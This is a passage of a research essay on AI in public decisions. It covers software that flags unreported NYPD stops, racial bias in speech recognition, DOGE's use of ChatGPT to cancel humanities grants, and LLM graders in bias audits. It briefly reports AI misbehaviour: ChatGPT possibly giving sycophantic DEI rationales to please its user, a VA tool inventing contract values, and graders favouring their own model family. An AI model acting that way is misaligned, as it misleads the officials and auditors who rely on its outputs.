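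| | 300 encounters at random | 300 with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported stops found | 56 | 109 |
| Share of viewings that find one | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| Share of all unreported stops found | 26% | 50% |

The University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* (2026) reports that reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops by viewing 25% of the footage, selected by software. Viewing a random quarter would find about a quarter of them. To find 109 of these stops at random, reviewers would have to watch about 580 encounters, so the software roughly doubles the number they find per hour. It would still send them to 191 encounters that were not stops.

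The gain across the whole archive is less certain. Voigt and colleagues suggest that nearly all of the top-scoring 3% of low-level recordings, about 5,490 a month in 2025, would be unreported stops. The 3% appears to be a mistake. The estimate rests on the seven encounters that the model ranked highest, all of which were unreported stops. Those seven are 3% of the 216 unreported stops but only 0.6% of the encounters, and 0.6% of the low-level recordings would be about 1,100 a month. Finding unreported stops in seven out of seven encounters is also compatible with a true rate as low as 65%.

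With a larger archive, reviewers could watch only the recordings with the most extreme scores, which should reduce false flags. But the judges found unreported stops in only about 3% of low-level encounters, and this lower base rate would produce more false flags, as it does with covenants.

Targeted viewing also misses stops that sound harmless. If three officers surround a man and chat politely, he may reasonably feel that he can't leave, but a transcript would not show that they surrounded him. In an essay for Vital City, a New York policy journal, the researchers say random audits should continue because they establish how common unreported stops are. A sample the software chose for being suspicious can't establish this by itself.

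### How officers ask to search someone

An officer with no other legal grounds for a search can still search a person who freely agrees. Under the NYPD's guide, the officer's request should elicit a clear yes or no. Officers who follow its suggested wording explain that the search depends on consent, check that the person understands, and then ask permission. Voigt and colleagues looked for key terms from that wording and for two common substitutes in every video linked to each consent search.

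| Term in the transcripts | Share of consent searches |
|---|---|
| "Search" | 46.0% |
| "You understand" | 20.8% |
| "Consent" | 12.7% |
| All three of these | 3.2% |
| "Check", used as a request | 36.7% |
| "Mind", used as a request | 16.8% |

The substitutes make it harder to know what someone has agreed to. "Check" sounds milder than "search". If an officer asks "Do you mind if I search you?", "no" could mean that the person doesn't mind or that the officer may not search. In the recordings, some people refuse by saying "yes" and others by saying "no".

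Transcription errors make the counts imprecise. In the corrected transcripts, "consent" came up in six encounters, and the automatic transcripts included it in four of those. Even if the software missed half of the searches with all three terms, the true share would be only about 6%. The counts can also be too high. When the researchers read 50 encounters that mentioned "consent", the first mention was an officer requesting or confirming consent in only 24. The guide does not require these exact words, so the other 97% of searches were not necessarily unlawful.

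The search also found a more serious discrepancy. In 2.7% of the encounters, someone (almost always a civilian) used a phrase such as "don't consent", but officers recorded that consent was given in 51% of these. That is about 24 encounters, few enough for a person to watch them all and check whether the civilian later agreed.

### Racial differences in the recordings

The estimated probability that a low-level encounter was a stop was 5 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for White people and others. Among unreported stops, the estimated probability of unconstitutional conduct was 17 points higher for Hispanic people and 22 points higher for Black people, after adjustment for gender, borough and local crime. Among reported stops, the differences after the same adjustment were small and could have been due to chance. Officers used "mind" requests in 20.6% of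 consent searches of Black people and 15.3% of consent searches of others. Commands were about 20% more frequent in consent searches of Black and Hispanic people.

The stop probabilities are weaker evidence about officers than they seem, because the classifier used civilians' words as well as officers'. It associated unreported stops with phrases such as "ain't got nothing" and "nothing on me", which civilians probably said. If officers treated two men identically, but one said "I ain't got nothing" and the other said "I don't have anything", the classifier could give their encounters different probabilities.

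Voigt and colleagues also trained a model only on encounters with Black people, and the gap in low-level encounters remained at about seven points. So the gap did not arise simply because the model had seen more stops of Black people and learned to associate their speech with stops. The model could still have learned that certain phrases common among Black New Yorkers signal a stop, and given lower scores to White people who expressed the same thing differently. Counting "mind" requests avoids this problem because officers make those requests.

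### Speech recognition still differs by race

All these measures depend on transcripts, and speech recognition has a long record of racial bias. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two features of African American English in 10,036 utterances: shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Both features were associated with errors. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

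Newer systems make far fewer errors, but most still transcribe Black speakers less accurately than White speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine systems on speech that people had recorded on their phones, and Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The difference from White speakers was statistically significant in eight. In the ninth, a large version of Whisper, the error rates were 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for White speakers, close enough for the difference to be chance. A small version of Whisper had rates of 36.3% and 23.3%, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), so a police department that chose a smaller model to save money could widen the gap.

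Other accents also matter in New York. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, mostly on people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard accents and the accent the systems handled worst shrank reliably in only two of eight collections of recordings.

Evidence from police settings is mixed. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Axon staff, tested 12 systems on simulated police work. Most did worse for African American, Asian and teenage speakers and for people with Southern accents. One of the older versions tested from Rev, the company behind New York's transcripts, had the smallest disparities, though not by a significant margin.

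In *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, Field, Verma and colleagues found no significant racial gap in transcription errors, but they tested only 20 real traffic stops. Their best system made errors in 12–13% of officers' words and 44–49% of words spoken by other people, who are further from the microphone. These error rates are reassuring for a study of how officers ask for consent, but less so for one that uses everybody's words. Voigt and colleagues give no transcription error rates by race.

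### How a biased tool can create or hide a racial gap

Suppose officers break a rule in 10% of encounters with each of two groups. A classifier finds 80% of the violations in each group, but its false-positive rate is 10% for Group B, compared with 5% for Group A, because Group B's transcripts are poor.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 80 | 80 |
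| Lawful encounters flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Measured rate | 12.5% | 17% |

An auditor who trusted the flags would report that officers violate the rule over a third more often with Group B, although they treat the groups equally. The measured rate is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and rearranging it gives

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

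For Group A, this is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. For Group B, it is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. The correction recovers the true rate of 10% in both groups.

The correction works only with separate error rates for each group. If the auditor used the average false-positive rate of 7.5% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 6.9% and 13.1%, and the false gap between them would grow from 4.5 points to 6.2.

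Bias in the tool can also hide real discrimination. Suppose the true violation rates are 10% for Group A and 15% for Group B. The tool has a 5% false-positive rate for both groups, but it finds 80% of violations in Group A and only 50% in Group B. The measured rates would be 12.5% and 11.8%, so officers would appear to treat Group B slightly better.

People have to check a sample from each group to learn the error rates, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If they checked 200 lawful encounters in Group B and the tool had wrongly flagged 10% of them, the false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 14%. The corrected violation rate could then be between about 4% and 15%. The consent study had only 102 searches of people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, so even checking every one would leave wide margins of error.

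The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. The first two judges disagreed on about 8% of the low-level encounters they reviewed, and a third had to decide. If reviewers judge encounters with one group more leniently, no correction based on their labels can remove that bias.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to correct machine labels, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. The auditor runs the classifier on every recording, has people check a random sample, and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels to the machine's overall rate:

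estimate = average machine label on all recordings + average of (human label − machine label) on the checked sample

Suppose the machine flags 17% of 100,000 recordings of Group B, and people check a random 500. The machine flagged 85 of these, but people find only 50 violations, so the machine's rate is 7 percentage points too high in this sample. Subtracting 7 points from 17% gives an estimate of 10% for all the recordings. The auditor doesn't need to estimate recall or the false-positive rate separately, and can correct averages, differences between groups and regressions in the same way.

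Uncertainty about the correction depends on how often people and the machine disagree. If they disagree often, the basic method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. A later version avoids this by multiplying every machine label by a weight before applying the formula. A weight of 0 removes the machine labels from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The auditor chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. With 500 human labels in each group of the example, the 95% margins of error would be roughly as follows.

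| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Basic method | ±2.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| With the best weight | ±1.9 points | ±2.2 points |

For Group B, the weighted method makes 500 human labels as informative as about 730. The gain is modest because the classifier is mediocre, and better transcripts would increase it. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but not systematically wrong if the sample is reasonably large.

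The sample that humans review must be random, which is another reason to keep random audits. The monitor's team already reviews 225 low-level encounters a quarter, or 900 a year. Those reviews could be used to correct a citywide estimate from the classifier, although estimates by race would need more reviews.

### Different models, different conclusions

Without such a correction, the choice of model can determine what a study finds. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested this on 37 labelling tasks from social science. It collected 13 million labels from language models, varying the model and instructions, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. These labels led to the wrong statistical conclusion in 31–50% of cases, even with highly capable models. Small changes in the set-up could turn a correct conclusion into an incorrect one.

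The temptation to try several prompts and publish the result one likes would be greater in an audit of New York's police than in those tasks, because both the department and its critics have a stake in the answer. The court could require both sides to agree on the model, the instructions and the sample for people to label before anyone sees the results. Correcting the model's estimates with human labels would also help, since two reasonable prompts should then give similar estimates, though with different margins of error.

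### Surveillance and control of the footage

Software that searches body-camera recordings for officers' mistakes could search for civilians just as easily. The cameras record bystanders, home addresses and conversations with victims, and a searchable transcript makes all of this easier to find. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* recommends removing identifying details before people review the footage and banning the use of accountability tools for surveillance.

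Field and colleagues suggest that transcribing only officers' speech would pose less risk to other people's privacy. This is a sensible aim, but software is still unreliable at separating speakers. When the researchers' system had to find the officers' speech itself, its error rate rose from 13% to 32%. For now, privacy depends mainly on rules about who may search the transcripts and for what purpose.

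Police departments also control most of the evidence. Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach* reports that only a few have opened their footage to researchers. In New York, the department and the researchers could not agree on data security, so transcribers had to work inside Axon's platform. Some transcribers could not use the platform and many left, which is why the study has 341 corrected transcripts instead of a corrected transcript for most of the videos. Officers switch the cameras on themselves, so the opening moments of a stop may be missing.

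A court ordered access here, but researchers elsewhere may have to use footage that is already public. *public-police-footage*, by Rosas-Smith, Bartelds and colleagues, provides code for turning police videos on YouTube into training data. The data could improve speech recognition, but it can't show how often officers break the rules, because published videos are not a random sample. In *Objecting to the NYPD’s Body Worn Cameras Operations Order*, Yu and Bogen asked the court in *Floyd* to require recording and a way for people to obtain footage of themselves. With that footage, a civilian could challenge an officer's account without waiting for an audit.

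Officers also have a privacy interest. A random audit covers a few of their encounters, while software could score everything they say on duty, including private talk with a partner. Their use of public power justifies close review of how they treat people, but not analysis of every conversation in the car. A department could limit the analysis to encounters with the public and require a person to watch the video before anyone acts on a score. In the simulated audit, little more than a third of the highest-scoring encounters were unreported stops, so disciplining officers on scores alone would be unfair.

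Scores could also help officers. VentureBeat's *The perils of AI analytics for police body cameras* reports that an adviser to Truleo, which sells scoring software, argues that departments could use it to find officers who are good at calming people down and learn from them. However, officers might learn to game the scores. Civilians benefit if officers start asking clearly for consent because software checks for it, but the audit becomes less reliable if officers merely avoid phrases that sound like a stop while still blocking someone's path.

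Finding more violations will achieve little if nobody acts on them. In 2024, NYPD reviewers identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches, but only eight led to formal discipline by a supervisor. In February 2025, the police commissioner acknowledged the failure and called for consequences for repeated errors. Recordings could help show whether that policy works. In California, the Stanford-affiliated team compared footage from before a training course with footage from up to four weeks after it, and found that officers became more likely to tell drivers why they had stopped them.

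## Choosing federal grants and contracts to cancel

In the spring of 2025, two US government officials relied on a language model to choose which research grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that has supported work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects since 1965. They relied on it much more directly than people relied on the software in the New York study, which only suggested which recordings to watch. In the first three days of April, the officials ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

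The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to cut federal spending. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled in their favour. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* reconstructs the review from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

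### Three weeks in March

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that institutions have often left out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then rated each grant made since January 2021 high, medium or low for its connection with DEI and related subjects, or "N/A" if they saw none.

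Before he first met NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had done his own search of the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels that he later admitted were subjective. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued, points out in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he did not search for "white" or "heterosexual". Fox testified that he discarded the resulting list, but McMahon treated the keyword search as part of the selection.

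After NEH sent over its staff's ratings, Fox turned to the grants the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT 1,162 descriptions and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and include an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Neither he nor Cavanaugh had ever worked in grant administration or judged humanities research. They relied on the short descriptions in the spreadsheet and did not open the applications or the experts' reviews.

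Fox combined ChatGPT's "Yes" answers with the grants that staff had flagged to make a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Where the label came from ChatGPT, he copied its explanation into a column headed "DEI Rationale". He sent the results to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that a language model had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald replied that some of the projects showed no DEI component and that DOGE should let them continue. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They also cancelled about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Fox then sent the notices under McDonald's name, from an email address outside the agency.

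### Why the question invited a "Yes"

One of the grants paid for a history called "How the City Became Plastic". According to its description, plastics companies persuaded or pushed American cities between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite their building codes and waste rules, which filled the cities with plastic. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and ended with the tag "#DEI". The explanation is an accurate summary of the project but contains no reason to connect it with DEI.

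A whaling museum wanted to design a display around a full-size whale skeleton. The description promised visitors an "inclusive, inquiry-based" experience, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because an inclusive experience "is aligned with DEI principles". The word "inclusive" was at least relevant, but it described the experience for visitors, and the display was about whaling. Applicants had good reason to use such language, because the law that created NEH directs it to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture and to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars and institutions.

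McMahon lists many other projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes", including the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the preservation of old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

The question's wording largely explains these answers. "At all" sets the lowest possible threshold, and almost any project in the humanities has some connection with culture, identity or access to knowledge. Trump's order had asked agencies to list grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI, which is much narrower. A documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, one of the worst attacks on Black Americans after the Civil War, is related to race, so it counts under Fox's question even though making it is not a diversity programme.

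The format probably made things worse. A model told to begin with "Yes" or "No" has to give an explanation that fits the answer it has already written. The 120-character limit also left no room for considerations on both sides, and the instructions did not allow the model to answer that the description was too short to tell.

McMahon suggests another possible cause, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. Language models tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested whether that happened here, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No". It did so for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, because the project "focuses on veterans". It answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences. These two cases resemble a swap test,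 though the descriptions differed in other ways. Researchers could run a proper swap test on the same spreadsheet. They could also replace "relate at all to" with "have as its main purpose" in the prompt and count how many answers change.

Some of the answers also broke Fox's instructions. According to ACLS (2026), which published a list of the documents in the case, Fox told ChatGPT in the prompt not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The explanation for the plastics project uses one and the explanation for the West Texas project uses the other. Anyone reading the spreadsheet could have seen that the model did not reliably follow its instructions.

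### What ChatGPT changed and what officials had already decided

McMahon does not give the number of "Yes" answers. The figure of 1,057 is too high, because it includes grants that NEH staff had flagged without ChatGPT. The other totals allow a rough estimate. The officials listed 1,477 grants to cancel, including 420 with no DEI label, and spared about 40 others that also had no label. If ChatGPT answered "No" for all of these roughly 460 unlabeled grants, it answered "Yes" for about 700 of the 1,162.

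| How a grant came to be cancelled | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| NEH staff had flagged it | about 355 |
| Staff had marked it "N/A", but ChatGPT answered "Yes" | about 700 |
| Neither had flagged it | 420 |

By this estimate, ChatGPT found a connection with DEI in about 60% of the grants in which the agency's staff had found none. The staff's ratings were also judgments, but a disagreement that large should have prompted someone to investigate.

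The table also shows that a "No" gave a grant little protection. The officials cancelled 420 of about 460 grants without a label, or 91%. They had targeted the previous administration's grants from the start. On 12 March, the day he first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent, which he wrote could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible. Cavanaugh treated grants from those years as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities.

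Most of the 700 labelled grants would probably have been cancelled even if ChatGPT had answered "No" every time. But the label meant that a grant could not be kept, because Cavanaugh confirmed that grants related to DEI could not go on the list to keep. If the officials had kept the labelled grants at the same rate as the unlabelled ones, about 60 more would have survived. That estimate may be too high, since the grants they kept were largely for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

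ChatGPT may have mattered more for the hundreds of written explanations it gave the officials, which looked like individual assessments. Without them, NEH's leaders might have resisted harder, or the officials might have settled for a shorter list. But the officials chose the target, wrote the question and overruled the person who objected.

### The ruling

McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government withdrew money it had already awarded to private scholars and writers based on views it disliked and their supposed association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as reasons to cancel grants. They were also *ultra vires*, or beyond the officials'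 legal powers, because Congress gave authority over these grants to NEH's chairperson and gave DOGE none.

The third ground would apply equally if Fox had read every description himself instead of using ChatGPT. The second depends much more on the model's output, because ChatGPT's explanations repeatedly gave a project's focus on Black, Jewish or female subjects as the reason for labeling it DEI. When lawyers asked Fox why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he agreed with ChatGPT and said it was "focused on a singular race".

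The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Fox had called the model's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant. McMahon compared the defence to that of a lawyer who submits invented citations and blames the AI that wrote them.

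The government also argued that it need not pay for speech it doesn't want to support, and that a new administration may set new priorities. McMahon accepted that it may do so for future grants, within the limits set by Congress. She found no limit on DEI in NEH's governing law, which if anything favours the subjects DOGE treated as disqualifying.

In McMahon's view, the government had acted for a forbidden reason whether or not ChatGPT's labels were correct, so a perfect classifier would have produced equally unconstitutional cancellations. The ruling does not establish that an agency breaks the law merely by relying on an untested model. The plaintiffs had also claimed that the decisions were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasoned explanations. Deciding that claim would have required McMahon to examine the quality of the review directly,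 but she left it undecided because the other grounds were enough.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and not to use the cancellations as grounds for spending the money elsewhere, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August she had 2.5% of the funds set aside for possible legal fees during the appeal. ACLS is pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to its *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

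Some of the damage will remain even if the grantees win every appeal. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor in Pennsylvania, had a $60,000 grant to write about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. She says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to do it. The cancellation notice arrived four weeks before the grant was due to begin.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used a language model to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The news organisation ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had written the tool. He told the model to label contracts "munchable" if, for example, they were several steps removed from patient care or covered work that VA's own staff could do. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

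These instructions were more specific than Fox's question, but they still required knowledge the model did not have. A contract does not show whether VA has enough trained staff to take over the work. The tool also gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and details of the supplier's work may come much later.

ProPublica found that the model also invented contract values. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. An error of nearly a thousandfold could move a trivial contract to the top of a list of possible savings. The model should not have been estimating these values, since an agency can look up what it has agreed to pay. Sorting the results by value would have exposed the problem within minutes, because a thousand contracts are very unlikely to have the same price.

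Lavingia replied that people checked the results, and said he would never advise anyone simply to do what his code recommended. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had since cancelled, though officials may have chosen some of them independently of the tool. It is also unclear how independently the reviewers judged the flags. People who review a model's recommendations often follow them, as the hiring experiments showed, so having a reviewer is weak reassurance. It would be more informative to know how many of the 2,000 flags the reviewers overturned, and whether they looked at the full contract or only at the model's summary.

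### Where the reviews could have caught their errors

The users of both tools could have discovered the failures with little effort before acting. At NEH, the officials could have started by writing down what counted as a DEI grant, for example one whose main purpose is to change how an institution recruits, trains or treats members of particular groups. Two people could then have applied the definition separately to 50 descriptions and compared their answers. If they disagreed about ten, the definition would have needed more work before anyone gave it to a model. Without a definition, nobody could show that a label was wrong, and Fox could defend any label afterwards.

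Relying on short descriptions was another weakness, and an avoidable one. One person could read 1,162 of them in about 39 hours, or a working week, at two minutes each. NEH staff had already read and rated the grants. Language models are most useful when people would otherwise leave millions of pages unread, but here the model repeated a small job that better-informed people had just finished. The time it saved could have been used to read the applications in doubtful cases.

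Fox could also have tested ChatGPT against the staff's ratings by giving it 100 grants that staff had rated "high" and 100 that they had rated "N/A", to see whether it could tell them apart. He might reasonably have objected that staff had an interest in protecting grants they had helped to award. In that case, outsiders could have rated a random sample without seeing either the staff's ratings or the model's. If they read 100 of the "Yes" answers and rejected 60, the true share of "Yes" answers that were wrong would probably lie between 50% and 70%, which is far too high to act on the list.

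At NEH, McDonald was able to recognise the mistakes. In his testimony, he rejected ChatGPT's reasons for several grants, including one to digitise old medical books with paper flaps that readers can lift. ChatGPT had connected that grant with DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald had raised the general problem before the notices went out, but he could only make recommendations. The officials were in a hurry, and Cavanaugh admitted that they had pretended to be under pressure from above to speed things up. A check works only if the person doing it has the time and authority to stop the decision, as the lawyers in Santa Clara do when they approve each change to a deed.

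The grantees might also have caught errors, but no one asked them. The notices took effect immediately and cited exceptional circumstances for skipping the usual procedure. They gave no reason specific to the project and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The 27 documents that the government first gave the court as evidence did not mention AI either. The spreadsheets came to light only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The historian of plastics could have answered ChatGPT's explanation in a sentence, but the plaintiffs did not publish the spreadsheet containing it until March 2026, eleven months after the grant ended.

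## Language models that test other language models

The officials at NEH could have tested ChatGPT by hand, because they had one question and 1,162 short descriptions, but nobody can test a general chatbot that way. If one in 1,000 of its replies contained a harmful stereotype, a person would have to read about 10,000 replies to find ten examples. Doing this for the 66 kinds of task and six models that OpenAI covered in a 2024 study would mean reading nearly four million replies. At a minute each, that would take 66,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work. Many of the replies would also come from private conversations.

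Researchers use language models for part of the testing. A model can write thousands of varied sentences or scenarios for swap tests. It can also grade the answers, which is useful when the answer is a story or a page of advice instead of a label or a number. Poor test cases will cause the audit to miss some biases or misread others, and bad grading will make the results wrong even when the test cases are good.

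### How 1.9 billion data points came about

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used a model mainly for writing. They ran a swap test on 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. For each set, they chose four tasks that an organisation might give a language model, such as rating a company's financial risk or deciding whether a country's action was credible.

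GPT-5.1 then wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, with X in place of the name. In one, X announces an ambitious policy plan but cannot support its funding claims when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. To vary the sentences, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 five random keywords each time and told it to avoid real places and events. They put each name into every sentence for the tasks that used that name, then ran the results through 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions.

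This audit needed no grader, because the models answered with labels. Each label has a number, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". The researchers multiplied each number by the probability the model gave to that label and added up the results. They then compared each name with all the others in the same sentence:

bias score = (score for this name − average score for all names) / standard deviation of the scores

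Averaging over all the sentences gives the name's overall score, which is positive if the name pulls a model towards favourable labels.

Suppose a model gives Sweden a 10% chance of being credible in the sentence above, for a score of 1.10. If the average country scores 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.02, Sweden's bias score is +2, which is very high. Even so, the model would label both Sweden and the average country "not credible". The measure detects small differences in probability but does not show how often a name changes the final answer.

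Invented sentences might also produce biases that real text would not. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues took four collections of real text (news, tweets, financial reports and fact-checked statements) and replaced the names with a placeholder. They generated synthetic sentences to match each collection, then calculated each name's bias score from both the real and the synthetic sentences. For one large Llama 3 model, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that synthetic and real sentences produce similar rankings of names. However, GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove revealing details, which may have made the two sets more alike. None of the four comparisons covered countries, where the audit found its largest gaps.

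### Politicians, countries and companies

| | Higher average score | Lower average score |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians by alignment | Centre, centre-left and left: +0.040 | Right and far right: −0.052 |
| Politicians by gender | Women: +0.075 | Men: −0.019 |
| Countries | Western industrialised: +0.277 | Global South: −0.053 |
| Companies | Western: +0.045 | Global South: −0.023 |

Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern had the highest score (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). The preference for women resembles the one that newer models showed in résumé tests. Women made up about 23% of the politicians from the centre to the left and 13% of those on the right, so this preference explains only a small part of the political gap, about a ninth if the gender gap is the same in both groups.

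Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Asking in Russian or Chinese reduced the biases but did not reverse them, and Russian and Chinese names did slightly worse in their own languages than in English. Scores also varied by task. Israel scored above average on three tasks but −0.43 when models judged breaches of international law, and financial companies did well on service quality but badly on regulatory violations. Averaging over tasks can therefore hide opposite biases, as it did with occupations in hiring.

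Larger models had somewhat stronger biases than smaller ones, averaging 0.105 against 0.076. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the average from 0.432 to 0.346. Both effects were small compared with the variation between names, at 0.29 standard deviations for model size and 0.09 for tuning. Statisticians usually call a difference of 0.2 small. Developers should not expect ordinary instruction tuning to remove these biases.

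It is harder to say how much of this is unfair. The name should make no difference when a sentence settles the answer, but if GPT-5.1 wrote some ambiguous sentences, a model could sensibly use what it knows about North Korea to interpret them. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect such knowledge. They also tested only models that anyone can download, on single sentences, so the figures do not cover GPT or Gemini, or models reading whole reports.

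### The same request under two names

An earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), used a model as the grader and drew on real conversations. It examined whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently because of their names, which it may have stored from an earlier chat, whereas most bias tests examine how a model judges other people, such as job applicants. The researchers generated replies to the same request for users with different names. GPT-4o then compared the replies without seeing the names and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. It reported overall patterns so that the research team did not have to read users' chats.

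The quality of the replies did not depend on the name. GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall. For older models, the rate reached about 1% in some areas. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion replies would include a million stereotyped ones, and individual users would be unlikely to notice.

OpenAI also had people rate a set of public chats. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones. GPT-4o also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may have stereotyped people less by race, or GPT-4o may have been worse at recognising racial stereotypes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

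Agreement can also be misleading when stereotypes are rare. A grader that always answered "no stereotype" would agree with people on about 999 of every 1,000 ordinary pairs of replies. The grader's recall would be more informative.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, the full study, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and OpenAI now uses the method in its standard evaluations. Other researchers have since tested more kinds of clue. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) gave three models Chilean first and last names across nine areas of use. Vocabulary, tone and content all varied with the name, most consistently in advice about employment. A surname in Chile can suggest both ethnicity and class, so the test can't show which of them affected the responses.

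Abeliuk and colleagues also reviewed studies that used dialect or a direct statement such as "I go to church", instead of a name, as a clue to the user's identity. Different clues often led to different conclusions about the same kind of bias. In realistic chat histories, models struggled to infer who the user was, and the topic of conversation sometimes served as a substitute. A low rate of stereotyping in tests that use names therefore does not rule out a higher rate for users who write in a dialect.

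### Graders that favour their relatives

The main objection to using a model as a grader is that it may share the faults of the model it grades or prefer text like its own. This preference is difficult to prove because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own text may earn its high rating by being better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the grader. The study used four families of open models, each made up of related models from one developer. Graders from every family chose between answers from every pair of families, and no model graded its own text. Simply comparing how often each family's graders chose their own family's answers with how often they chose other families' answers makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, but mainly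 because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's graders | Support from the other families' graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Every model family received higher scores when the grader came from the same family. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for which answers human experts preferred, although the two experts agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since each word of text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader as a word of other text.

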